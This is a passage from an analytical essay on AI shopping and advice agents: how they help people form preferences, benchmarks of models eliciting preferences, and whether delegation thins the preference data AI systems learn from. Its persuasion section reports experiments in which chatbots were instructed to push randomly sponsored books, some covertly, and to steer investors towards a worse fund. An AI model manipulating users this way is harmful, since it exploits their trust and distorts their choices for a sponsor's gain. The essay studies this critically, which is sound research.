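Some people worry about losing the activity itself. The survey asked respondents how concerned they were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the whole task. Those who worried more wanted to delegate less, but trust in the AI was a stronger predictor. After adjusting for other differences, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with a fall of 0.08 points in how much people wanted the AI to do, also on a five-point scale, while each extra point of trust went with a rise of 0.47. People who had already used AI for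 a task also wanted it to do slightly more of that task, either because using it had made them more willing or because they had been more willing to begin with.

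## AI agents that help people work out what they want

A viewer who always follows a recommender's picks is slower to learn what she likes. But an AI system can also leave the choice to her and help her form preferences by talking with her. After such a conversation, the boot buyer might have a view about lugs that she would never have formed alone.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues model this kind of conversation using a distinction from economics between search, experience and credence features of a product. Shoppers already have a view on search features, so an agent only has to ask about them. They need to see examples before they can form a view on experience features. Credence features mean little to them until someone explains what the features do. Shoppers in the model start with opinions on a few search features, and each message from the agent can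 add more opinions if it is the right kind of message for the feature.

When an agent asks the boot buyer about colour, she says brown, but she can't say how wide the boots should be because she doesn't know that widths vary. Seeing a narrow boot next to a wide one reminds her of shoes that pinched, and she asks for wide. Pictures of soles don't help her choose a lug depth, but once the agent explains which depth suits which ground, she thinks of the wet rock on her route and has a preference.

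Saracay and colleagues also asked 25 people, mostly young and recruited by word of mouth, to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, people could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. After seeing examples, they stated a preference for 85% of the features they had been unsure about, compared with 75% after reading explanations.

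The study counted any written answer as a preference and didn't ask people again a week later, so the answers may not reflect settled preferences. It also had no comparison group that had to answer without help. Ariely and colleagues' students readily named prices when they had to, even though an arbitrary number had influenced those prices.

### Five turns with a shopping agent

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark for AI agents that recommend products. The agent talks for up to five turns with a shopper simulated by a language model, searches a catalogue and writes a report on the items it recommends. The shopper then picks one. Each shopper is based on a real person's record of clothes, films or books, and the right answer is an item that person recently bought or rated highly.

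| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The table shows how often shoppers got the right item. The models had little trouble searching. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, its average score was 94.3%, compared with about 28% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and about 28% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

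These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well score higher. Judging from the transcripts, some of the failures seem easy to fix. None of the models explained a technical feature without being asked. They showed plenty of items, but often described them only by features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, shoppers formed 61% of their possible preferences instead of 44%, and found the right item 46% of the time instead of 36%.

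The benchmark probably understates how much an agent can learn by asking. It sorts features by comparing each person's past purchases with the catalogue. If someone has bought hooded clothes about as often as chance would predict, the simulated version of that person can't say whether they want a hood until they see an example. This was the case for 97 of the 100 clothes shoppers, although most real people could answer that question at once.

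Because the shopper's target item is fixed, the benchmark also rewards agents only for discovering an existing preference. A real shopper might have been equally happy with a dozen other sweaters, but an agent that helped her form a lasting preference for one of those would fail.

### Preferences that form along the way

*ACCORD* (2026) tests how agents handle preferences that emerge or change during a task. For example, a runner may learn that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates only when an agent mentions a pair, and then decide she wants them. In the benchmark, this is a triggered preference. The benchmark also includes preferences the user hasn't mentioned, preferences she is flexible about, and preferences that can't be met, such as a colour that is out of stock. In that last case, the agent has to find out what she would accept instead.

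Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each worked through 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks.

Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping. On a scale where 1 means fully satisfied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 for requirements that users had merely left out and 0.23 for triggered preferences. In travel, triggered preferences were about as hard as impossible ones, with scores of 0.65 and 0.61. Telling the models to check before each step whether they were unsure of the user's wishes did not consistently help.

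Here too, the scenarios are built backwards from a product or booking that counts as correct, which can produce odd triggered preferences. One simulated shopper wants a protein powder with exactly 19 servings, but reveals this only if the agent mentions that number.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help people find out what they want from a piece of writing or a drawing. They started from finished works and had a language model arrange each work's features in a tree, from vague to specific. A simulated user might know only that she wants a poem about an animal. If the model offers a poem about a dog, she realises she wants one about a pet, and later one about a tabby cat. The model earns a point for each preference it brings out and loses up to one point for a long reply.

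In creative writing, the best version of one small model, Qwen3-8B, brought out 45% of the preferences that the test counted. The same model with only an instruction to help users explore brought out 39% and wrote about 50% more text. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with that instruction than without it, mainly because it asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't yet answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

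Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference. This could mean that people were gradually discovering what they wanted, or that they were staying consistent with an arbitrary first answer, as the students who priced wine and keyboards did.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover preferences, not how they construct them. Their simulated users can adopt only preferences that are already in the tree, but an agent could talk real users into others. If a company rewarded an agent for each new preference its customers expressed, the agent would get the same reward for talking someone into a preference as for helping her discover one.

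### Whose preference it is

An agent that helps someone form a preference decides which examples she sees and which features she hears about. In one controlled shopping experiment, people gave a feature more weight in their purchases when a recommendation agent included it. The effect could persist when they later chose without the agent. An agent that asks the boot buyer about lugs may therefore make her care more about them, even if it never recommends a particular depth.

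Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a much stronger test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were "sponsored". These were picked at random, so they were no more likely than the others to suit a reader's existing tastes.

| How readers met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
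|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

If readers had chosen by taste alone, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so most of those who picked one after talking to the persuasive chatbot would probably have chosen something else without it. Only 22% of the people who talked to that chatbot reported noticing any bias. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the labels helped.

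Readers could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade kept it about as often as the others. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, but most of those who had kept their book still did. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. It can't have been very strong, though, since more than 60% of readers in every group preferred the dollar. Perhaps many of the books would have suited them about equally well, and the chatbot settled a choice that their tastes had left open.

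A user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent found out what she wanted. People in the study rated the chatbots more highly than the search engine, but they were no more confident that their book was a good fit.

### Friends, shops and teachers

People had help forming their preferences before AI. A friend recommends a wide-fitting boot, a shop assistant explains what the lugs on the sole do, and a teacher introduces a student to poetry. If preferences formed with help don't count as a person's own, people have hardly any of their own.

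Economists had a version of this argument long before chatbots. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that satisfying wants can't justify production if the production creates those wants, though he accepted that wants with strange or frivolous origins may be worth satisfying. He compared people who praise such production to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself.

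In his reply, *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed that people would not want most of what civilisation offers if nobody provided it, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. For example, nobody would want to read novels in a world without any, but a reader's love of novels is still her own.

Hayek's reply rebuts the claim that a preference is worthless because an agent helped to form it, but it doesn't answer Galbraith's point about justification, which applies to AI agents. If an agent has shaped the standard its user judges the result by, the company behind the agent can't cite her approval as proof that it served her well.

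An agent may also be better at persuading than the people it replaces. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, compared the two in a choice with a right answer. Participants picked one of two funds that followed the same index and differed only in their fees. What an investor gets back is proportional to

(x − β) × (1 − α)

where x is the amount she pays in each period, β is a fixed charge on each payment, and α is the share that the provider takes at the end. Suppose she pays in 100. With a charge of 1 and a final fee of 5%, the result is 99 × 0.95 = 94.05. With a charge of 4 and a final fee of 1%, it is 96 × 0.99 = 95.04, so the second fund is better however the market performs. If she pays in only 40, the first fund is better.

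The share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when a chatbot promoted that fund, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but the bank's chatbot had a larger effect, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. These advisers were ordinary participants. People who reported working as financial advisers were more persuasive than they were, but still less persuasive than the chatbot.

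Everyone in this experiment presumably wanted more money, so the advice changed their beliefs about the funds rather than what they valued. Still, the result weakens the reply that people have always influenced one another. The kind of influence may be familiar, but the chatbot had more of it than a person paid to do the same job. One company's agent can also push millions of people towards the same boot, whereas a shopper's friends have different tastes and rarely earn anything from her purchase.

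### Judging agents by how preferences develop

If people can't avoid being influenced, the practical task is to decide which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran propose judging AI systems by how they affect a person's preferences over time, instead of by how well they satisfy the preferences she has at one moment. In their model, her preferences, her beliefs and the state of the world all change together, partly in response to what the system does and how it presents her options. The system should improve her well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

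- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't set her immediate wants too much against her longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she doesn't look back on what happened with too much regret.
- **Bounded influence:** it doesn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

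The second condition has the weakness Galbraith pointed out. The person looks back with the preferences she has at the end, so a chatbot that persuades readers thoroughly enough would pass. The fourth condition would rule out the chatbot that promoted the worse fund if it misled people about the fees, but not one that sold a book using only true statements.

Limiting influence therefore falls mainly to the third condition. Kanwal and Tran define the gap at time t as

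gap(t) = d(average preferences with the system, average preferences under a baseline)

where d is some measure of distance, and the baseline is what would have happened otherwise, for example without the system. No single gap may exceed a ceiling, and the gaps added together may not exceed a budget.

Awkwardly, this formula can count a useful lesson as a greater influence than a brief craze. Suppose an explanation permanently raises the weight that the boot buyer gives to lugs from 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is 0.2 at every measurement, so over ten occasions it uses 2.0 of the budget. A craze that raised the weight by 0.5 for two occasions would use only 1.0, although the ceiling might rule it out.

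Another problem is that averaging can hide influence. An agent could toss a coin and talk the buyer into deep or shallow lugs accordingly. Her preferences, averaged over the two outcomes, could be the same as they would have been without the agent. The formula would then show no influence, even though the coin toss determined what she wanted.

Kanwal and Tran offer the formulas as a starting point. They leave open how to measure distance, how much influence to allow, how to estimate errors in people's beliefs and which baseline to use. A system would also have to infer people's preferences from what they say and do, and asking people what they want can change their answer.

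How an agent compares with friends and teachers also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no help. For the boot buyer, a baseline of no help would count everything she learned about lugs as the agent's influence. If the baseline were a shop assistant on commission, an agent could push her towards the most expensive pair as hard as the assistant would, and the formula would show no influence.

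## Whether delegation would leave AI systems less to learn from

An agent that explains lugs to the boot buyer can leave her with a preference she didn't have before. An agent that buys the boots for her may leave her with none. If most people let agents buy for them, AI systems that learn from human preferences might have fewer of them to learn from. The argument has four steps:

1. People's preferences settle largely through choosing between options and trying them.
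2. People who delegate choose less, and may try a narrower range of things.
3. People who delegate widely will therefore have fewer settled preferences.
4. AI systems that learn from people's preferences will therefore have less to learn from.

This argument is about how many settled preferences people have, and it would apply even if every agent served its user faithfully and never tried to change anyone's mind. A separate worry is that an AI system might score better by its own measure if it changed what people want, for instance by making viewers easier to please.

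The claim that preferences settle through choosing is truer of some preferences than others. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* supports a strong version, close to Bem's self-perception theory. It cites an experiment in which people justified choosing a jam they hadn't chosen, much as others justified choosing faces they had turned down. If people do infer their tastes from their past choices, someone who makes few choices has little evidence to infer them from. But people's liking for foods is stable and partly heritable, so some preferences probably settle without much choosing.

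The conclusion also combines two losses, the loss of a record of people's choices and the loss of the preferences themselves. A woman who has bought the same coffee for ten years and now lets an agent reorder it still has the preference, though she makes no new choices for a system to learn from. A man who lets an agent pick his first hiking boots also leaves no record of his own choices, and he may have no preference to record.

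### Thirteen choices or written instructions

If people choose less, AI systems will have to rely more on what people tell them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how much an AI loses when it relies on people's instructions rather than their choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. People could look back at their own choices while writing, and they had a reason to write good instructions because the agents' picks could determine their bonuses. Finally, everyone made 13 new choices.

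Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's new choices from different kinds of information.

| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote after seeing the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices have a statistically reliable but small advantage over instructions, of less than half a question out of 13. An AI also needed very few choices to match the instructions. Two were enough if they came from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to bring out common departures from the standard theory of rational choice.

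People seem to have lost information when they put their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI-written ones averaged 1,546 and predicted about as well as the choices themselves. But the result depends on which AI writes the instructions. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions were no better than people's own.

The gap was largest for people whose choices were hardest to reconcile with the standard theory. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, then switch to the larger prize when the chances of winning either are cut by the same factor. Ellis and Huang gave people four opportunities to show effects of this kind. For each effect a person showed, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the AI that had instructions and 2.6 points lower for the AI that had choices. Ellis and Huang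 suggest that these people have more complex preferences, which are harder to put into words. But both AIs predicted them less accurately, which would also make sense if their preferences were less settled.

People were poor judges of which source would serve them better. Choices predicted better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Ellis and Huang asked everyone to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. Those who picked the agent with their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. The agent with their choices did do better on average for the people who picked it, but by much less than they expected.

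OpenAI gives instructions a central place in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. This conflicts less with the experiment than it seems to, because an instruction also gives permission. If a woman tells an agent to book the cheaper flight, the agent should not book the more expensive one because her past choices suggest she would like it more. The new Spec also allows for other evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that it asks the model to understand what people want instead of following their words literally, and has new sections on using past chats and memories.

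The experiment may understate what would happen if people stopped choosing. Participants had made 13 choices just before writing their instructions, and could consult those choices as they wrote. Someone who had delegated such decisions for years would have to write from a much vaguer idea of what she wanted. On the other hand, people's preferences about risk are unusually unsteady, and people may describe their taste in food or films more accurately.

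### A simple model

The extent to which delegation would reduce settled preferences depends on how quickly preferences settle and become unsettled. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose that each year a share r of a woman's unsettled preferences settle, and a share k of her settled ones come unsettled because her circumstances, her tastes or the products change. Let s be the share of her preferences that are settled. It stops changing when as many preferences settle as come unsettled:

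r(1 − s) = ks, which gives s = r/(r + k)

Delegation affects r. Let f be the rate at which her preferences would settle if she made every choice herself, d the share of choices she delegates, and e the share of the usual learning that survives when she delegates. Then

r = f(1 − d + ed)

Let f be 0.5 and k be 0.1. If she delegates nothing, r is 0.5 and the settled share is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If she delegates 90% of her choices and learns nothing from the delegated ones, r falls to 0.05 and the settled share falls to 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. If she learns half as much from each delegated choice as from one she makes herself, r is 0.275 and the settled share is 0.73.

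| Share of choices she delegates | e = 0 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

With these numbers, how much delegation matters depends on e. If half the learning survives (e = 0.5), going from 50% delegation to 90% lowers the settled share only from 0.79 to 0.73. If none survives (e = 0), the same increase cuts the share by more than half. An e of just 0.11 is enough to keep half her preferences settled at 90% delegation. An agent that helps people work out what they want could push e above 1, leaving them with more settled preferences than if they had chosen alone.

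With 90% delegation and no learning, the settled share would fall gradually, from 0.83 to 0.56 after five years and 0.43 after ten. If she then went back to making all her own choices, it would rise to 0.67 within a year. The recovery figure assumes that she would still learn from her choices as well as she did before.

Delegation matters less for preferences that rarely come unsettled. If k is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the settled share is still 0.83 even with 90% delegation and no learning. A liking for familiar foods may be this stable, but a preference between phones probably isn't, because phones change every year.

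The model counts a preference as settled even if it is mistaken, as with the diner who always orders her second-favourite dish. It also treats every preference as equally important and equally easy to form.

### How much learning survives

Nobody has measured e directly, but experiments on parts of the process mostly suggest that it is between 0 and 1.

When a computer picked holidays at random, people didn't come to like its picks more, so delegation may remove any liking that comes from choosing for oneself. People also seem to learn less about things they haven't chosen. *Autonomy in learning* reports two experiments in which people remembered objects better when they could choose. Having a choice helped even when they didn't get what they had picked. If people build preferences from memory, as Weber and Johnson argue, someone who delegates will have less to draw on the next time anyone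 asks what she wants.

An outcome may also affect people's later choices more when they chose the option themselves. In *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, people sometimes chose which of two tasks to do and sometimes had to do the one they were given. They were more likely to repeat a task they had chosen, and a lasting preference for one task couldn't fully explain this. In two of the experiments, rewards also affected people's next choice more if they had chosen the task themselves. So a good dinner might teach a woman less about her tastes if her agent ordered it. These were brief laboratory tasks, though, and she might pay more attention to a dinner.

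The simulated viewers who always followed a recommender still learned about their tastes, but more slowly, and they largely caught up if they sometimes had to choose for themselves. In the illustrative model, too, making a few choices oneself makes a large difference. If people learn nothing from the choices they delegate, the settled share is 0 for someone who delegates everything and 0.60 for someone who delegates 70%.

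What people learn from delegated choices also depends on how varied those choices are. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages, 50 times for each of 1,000 American users. The user followed both pages in each pair, so either suited her to some extent. Compared with random choices from the same pairs, the AI favoured popular pages and covered a narrower range of topics. When it had a profile of the user, its choices were closer to random in popularity, but topic variety fell further, by 0.31 standard deviations rather than 0.21.

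In a second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and AI agents picked the same number for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose items that were far more popular than people's own picks. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose items that were less popular than people's own picks, but its selections were less varied than those of the agent without a summary.

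No one in these studies experienced the results of an agent's choices, so the studies don't show whether people would have learned less. But if an agent picks from a narrower range, people have fewer chances to discover a taste. Sometimes picking something unusual could help, though it would make a few evenings worse.

If people infer their tastes from past choices, they may also settle on preferences that came from the agent. For example, a man who finds five years of the same shampoo in his order history may conclude that he likes the brand, having forgotten that his agent picked it. In the model, this would raise e. But a system that learned from his preference would only be learning what another system had picked for him.

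The evidence therefore suggests that e varies from choice to choice. It is probably well above zero for dinners, films and boots, which people experience for themselves. It may be close to zero for many choices about insurance or flight times, such as the flight Maya's agent rebooked, because living with one option shows little about how much a person would have given up for another.

### When agents' choices look like people's

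Delegation could leave fewer records of human choices, and could also make those records less reliable if agents' choices enter them unnoticed. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in mathematics, comparing how people and AI agents contribute to projects that rewrite proofs in a language a computer can check. The agents' preferences differed from people's in that the agents avoided helping with certain definitions, such as those at the centre of a proof. The measured difference is a lower bound, because agents may have written some of the work credited to people, which would make the two groups look more alike.

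Suppose people choosing between boots A and B pick A 30% of the time, and agents pick it 70% of the time. The standard formula of value learning would put A behind B by 0.85 based on people's choices alone. Now suppose agents made 40% of the choices in a dataset that a developer thinks is entirely human. A's share is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%, and the formula puts A behind by only 0.16. If agents made 60% of the choices, A's share would be 54%, and the developer would conclude that people prefer A.

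Developers can avoid this error by labelling which choices agents made, but labels wouldn't help if people changed their own choices to suit the agents. According to the study of proofs, mathematicians who want more help might start writing definitions that agents are more willing to work on, reducing variety and innovation. These would still be human choices, but they would partly reflect what the agents prefer.

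### Old data, reactions and other people

People have left decades of records of their purchases, ratings and messages, so AI systems may not need many new choices to learn from. The experiment with lotteries gives this some support, since two choices were enough to match people's written instructions, as long as they weren't between easy pairs. Old records should also remain useful for tastes that change slowly, such as those in food.

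Old records of people's choices are less useful for preferences that change. If a tenth of settled preferences become unsettled each year, only about 35% stay settled for ten years straight. Old records also don't show what someone thinks of products that didn't exist at the time, so a system would have to predict this from more general tastes, such as a liking for comfort. Someone who has delegated since childhood has no old choices for a system to use. Young people's values also seem to change more than older people's, so a short record from someone's youth would go out of date sooner.

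When people delegate a choice to AI, systems can still learn from how people react to what they get. The buyer can still return her boots or complain about them. Some methods of value learning already rely on judgments people make afterwards. Kanwal and Tran summarise earlier work showing that systems that learn by imitating people favour the preferences people had at the start, recommenders favour what engages people right away, and RLHF favours how people judge the result later. If people delegated widely, developers could rely more on later judgments.

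But a person's reaction to what they got reveals less about the other options than a choice would. If the buyer rates her boots 7 out of 10, the agent doesn't learn whether she would have preferred the pair beside them. It could find out by varying what it buys and comparing her reactions. This works for frequent purchases such as dinners, but not for houses. Ratings also vary, even when one person rates the same thing twice.

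Other people's data can fill many of the gaps. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the AI with no data about a person still predicted 65% of her choices, and giving it 13 of her choices added only nine percentage points. A recommender can suggest films to a new viewer because thousands of others have rated them. If only a few people still choose for themselves, their choices may be enough to show common tastes. A random sample of about 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share who prefer one boot to another to within three percentage points, however large the population is.

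Unusual tastes would be harder to learn. Suppose 1% of a country's 50 million people still choose their own boots. That is 500,000 people, but only about 50 of them would have a taste found in one person in 10,000. The people who still choose may also differ from everyone else. If they are mostly keen hikers, a system that learned from them might buy boots with deep treads for people who only walk the dog.

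This reply also works only while some people keep choosing for themselves. Each of them provides information that helps everybody else's agent, but has little reason to consider that when deciding whether to delegate. Developers could pay people to choose, as they already pay people to compare chatbot answers. However, paid raters don't have to live with their choices, so they may learn less from making them.

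### Delegating only what doesn't matter

People might hand over only trivial choices and use the time they save to think harder about important ones. They would then have fewer settled preferences about washing powder and perhaps more about where to live.

Wheeler and colleagues' survey gives limited support for this. People wanted to delegate least in mental health and emotional support. Among those who described the help they wanted during emotional distress, 92% asked the AI to assist or work with them, while for scheduling appointments, 77% asked it to carry out the task.

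But people did not consistently keep for themselves the tasks that mattered most to who they are. The survey asked how much the results of each task affected their long-term well-being or identity. After adjusting for trust, area of life and other differences, each extra point on this scale went with a change of 0.01 points in how much people wanted to delegate, with both measured on five-point scales. The margin of error is about 0.04 points either way, so any real effect is probably small. People were also about as willing to delegate creative work as tasks at work, though one might expect them to want their own tastes to guide creative work.

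People might not form many more settled preferences with the time they save, either. Suppose a woman gives extra thought to the important choices she keeps, and this raises f in the illustrative model from 0.5 to 0.7. The settled share of her preferences about those choices rises only from 0.83 to 0.88, because most were already settled. If she delegates 90% of her trivial choices and learns nothing from the delegated ones, the settled share of her preferences about trivial choices falls to 0.33. She may still be better off, because knowing where she wants to live matters much more than knowing which washing powder she prefers.

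Her record might also become more informative as it gets shorter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and should give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. If people delegate mostly hasty choices, a system would mainly lose the evidence that deserves the least weight.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

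A shortage of settled preferences would matter less if AI systems were designed to serve something other than preferences, and some researchers already doubt that preferences are the right target. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare relate. They question whether these systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare. If they are right, some of the records that delegation would make scarcer were never a good guide to welfare.

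Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct preferences, and argue that AI systems should learn the reasons and values people construct them from. They divide a decision into three stages. The boot buyer first evaluates each pair separately for safety, comfort and price. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, which may leave some pairs unranked. Finally, she decides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may learn roughly what words such as "helpful" or "healthy" mean from how people use them in writing. An agent might similarly learn from people's writing what makes a boot safe, even if the buyer has never ranked any boots.

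Delegating the weighing stage would then most reduce what AI systems can learn. An agent can know what makes a boot safe without knowing how much comfort or money this buyer would give up for safety. If she works out such trade-offs only when she has to, the agent can't look up the answer either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, not its user's preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, which could require the assistant to be honest, keep within a budget and ask before doing anything irreversible. It can follow all of these without knowing whether its user prefers deep lugs.

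An AI agent can't work out which boots to buy from negotiated standards alone. A good human assistant choosing between two pairs still tries to work out which the customer would like. People also need views of their own to negotiate standards. Travellers who have never compared flights may find it hard to say when an agent should trade a lower fare for an earlier start.

Another possible target is what people would want after careful thought. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to deliberate. If someone might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can point this out and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

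That restriction leaves the thinking to the user. If she never does any, the agent has only its prediction and no considered judgment to check it against. An agent that aims at considered judgments therefore needs fewer routine choices to learn from, but it still depends on people making some decisions carefully.

### Wants nobody has read, and wants nobody has

In the illustrative model, the settled share of people's preferences falls from 0.83 to 0.33 when they delegate 90% of their choices and learn nothing from those choices. What this drop means depends on whether people discover or construct their preferences.

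If people discover their preferences rather than construct them, the ones they haven't discovered still exist. The buyer who has never compared boots still has wide feet and would dislike a narrow pair. An agent can predict this from her measurements and from what similar people like, and a few days of walking will test the prediction. Delegation makes her preferences harder to learn and an agent's mistakes harder for her to notice, but better methods could recover much of the loss. She could also start choosing again and discover what she had missed. Until then, an agent that buys her narrow boots goes against a preference she already has, even if she can't say what is wrong.

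If people form preferences by choosing, some of the preferences missing from the data don't exist. A system that uses the standard formula will still assign a value to each boot, but she has no preference for those values to match. More data about her won't reveal one. Neither will asking her, because she may form a preference as she answers, and a different question might have led her to a different one.

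In that case, she may lose nothing by getting whichever pair the agent picks, because if five pairs would serve her equally well, no choice among them goes against her wishes. But she also has no preference by which to judge the agent's pick. If she grows used to the pair it buys, a later system could learn that she prefers that pair, based on evidence that came from the first agent's arbitrary choice.

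Most people are probably in both positions at once. Maya will like or dislike tonight's dinner whoever planned it, so her agent has something to find out. She may also have a rough limit on what she would pay to avoid a dawn flight. But if she has never had to choose between paying more and flying at dawn, there may be no exact figure for her agent to discover.
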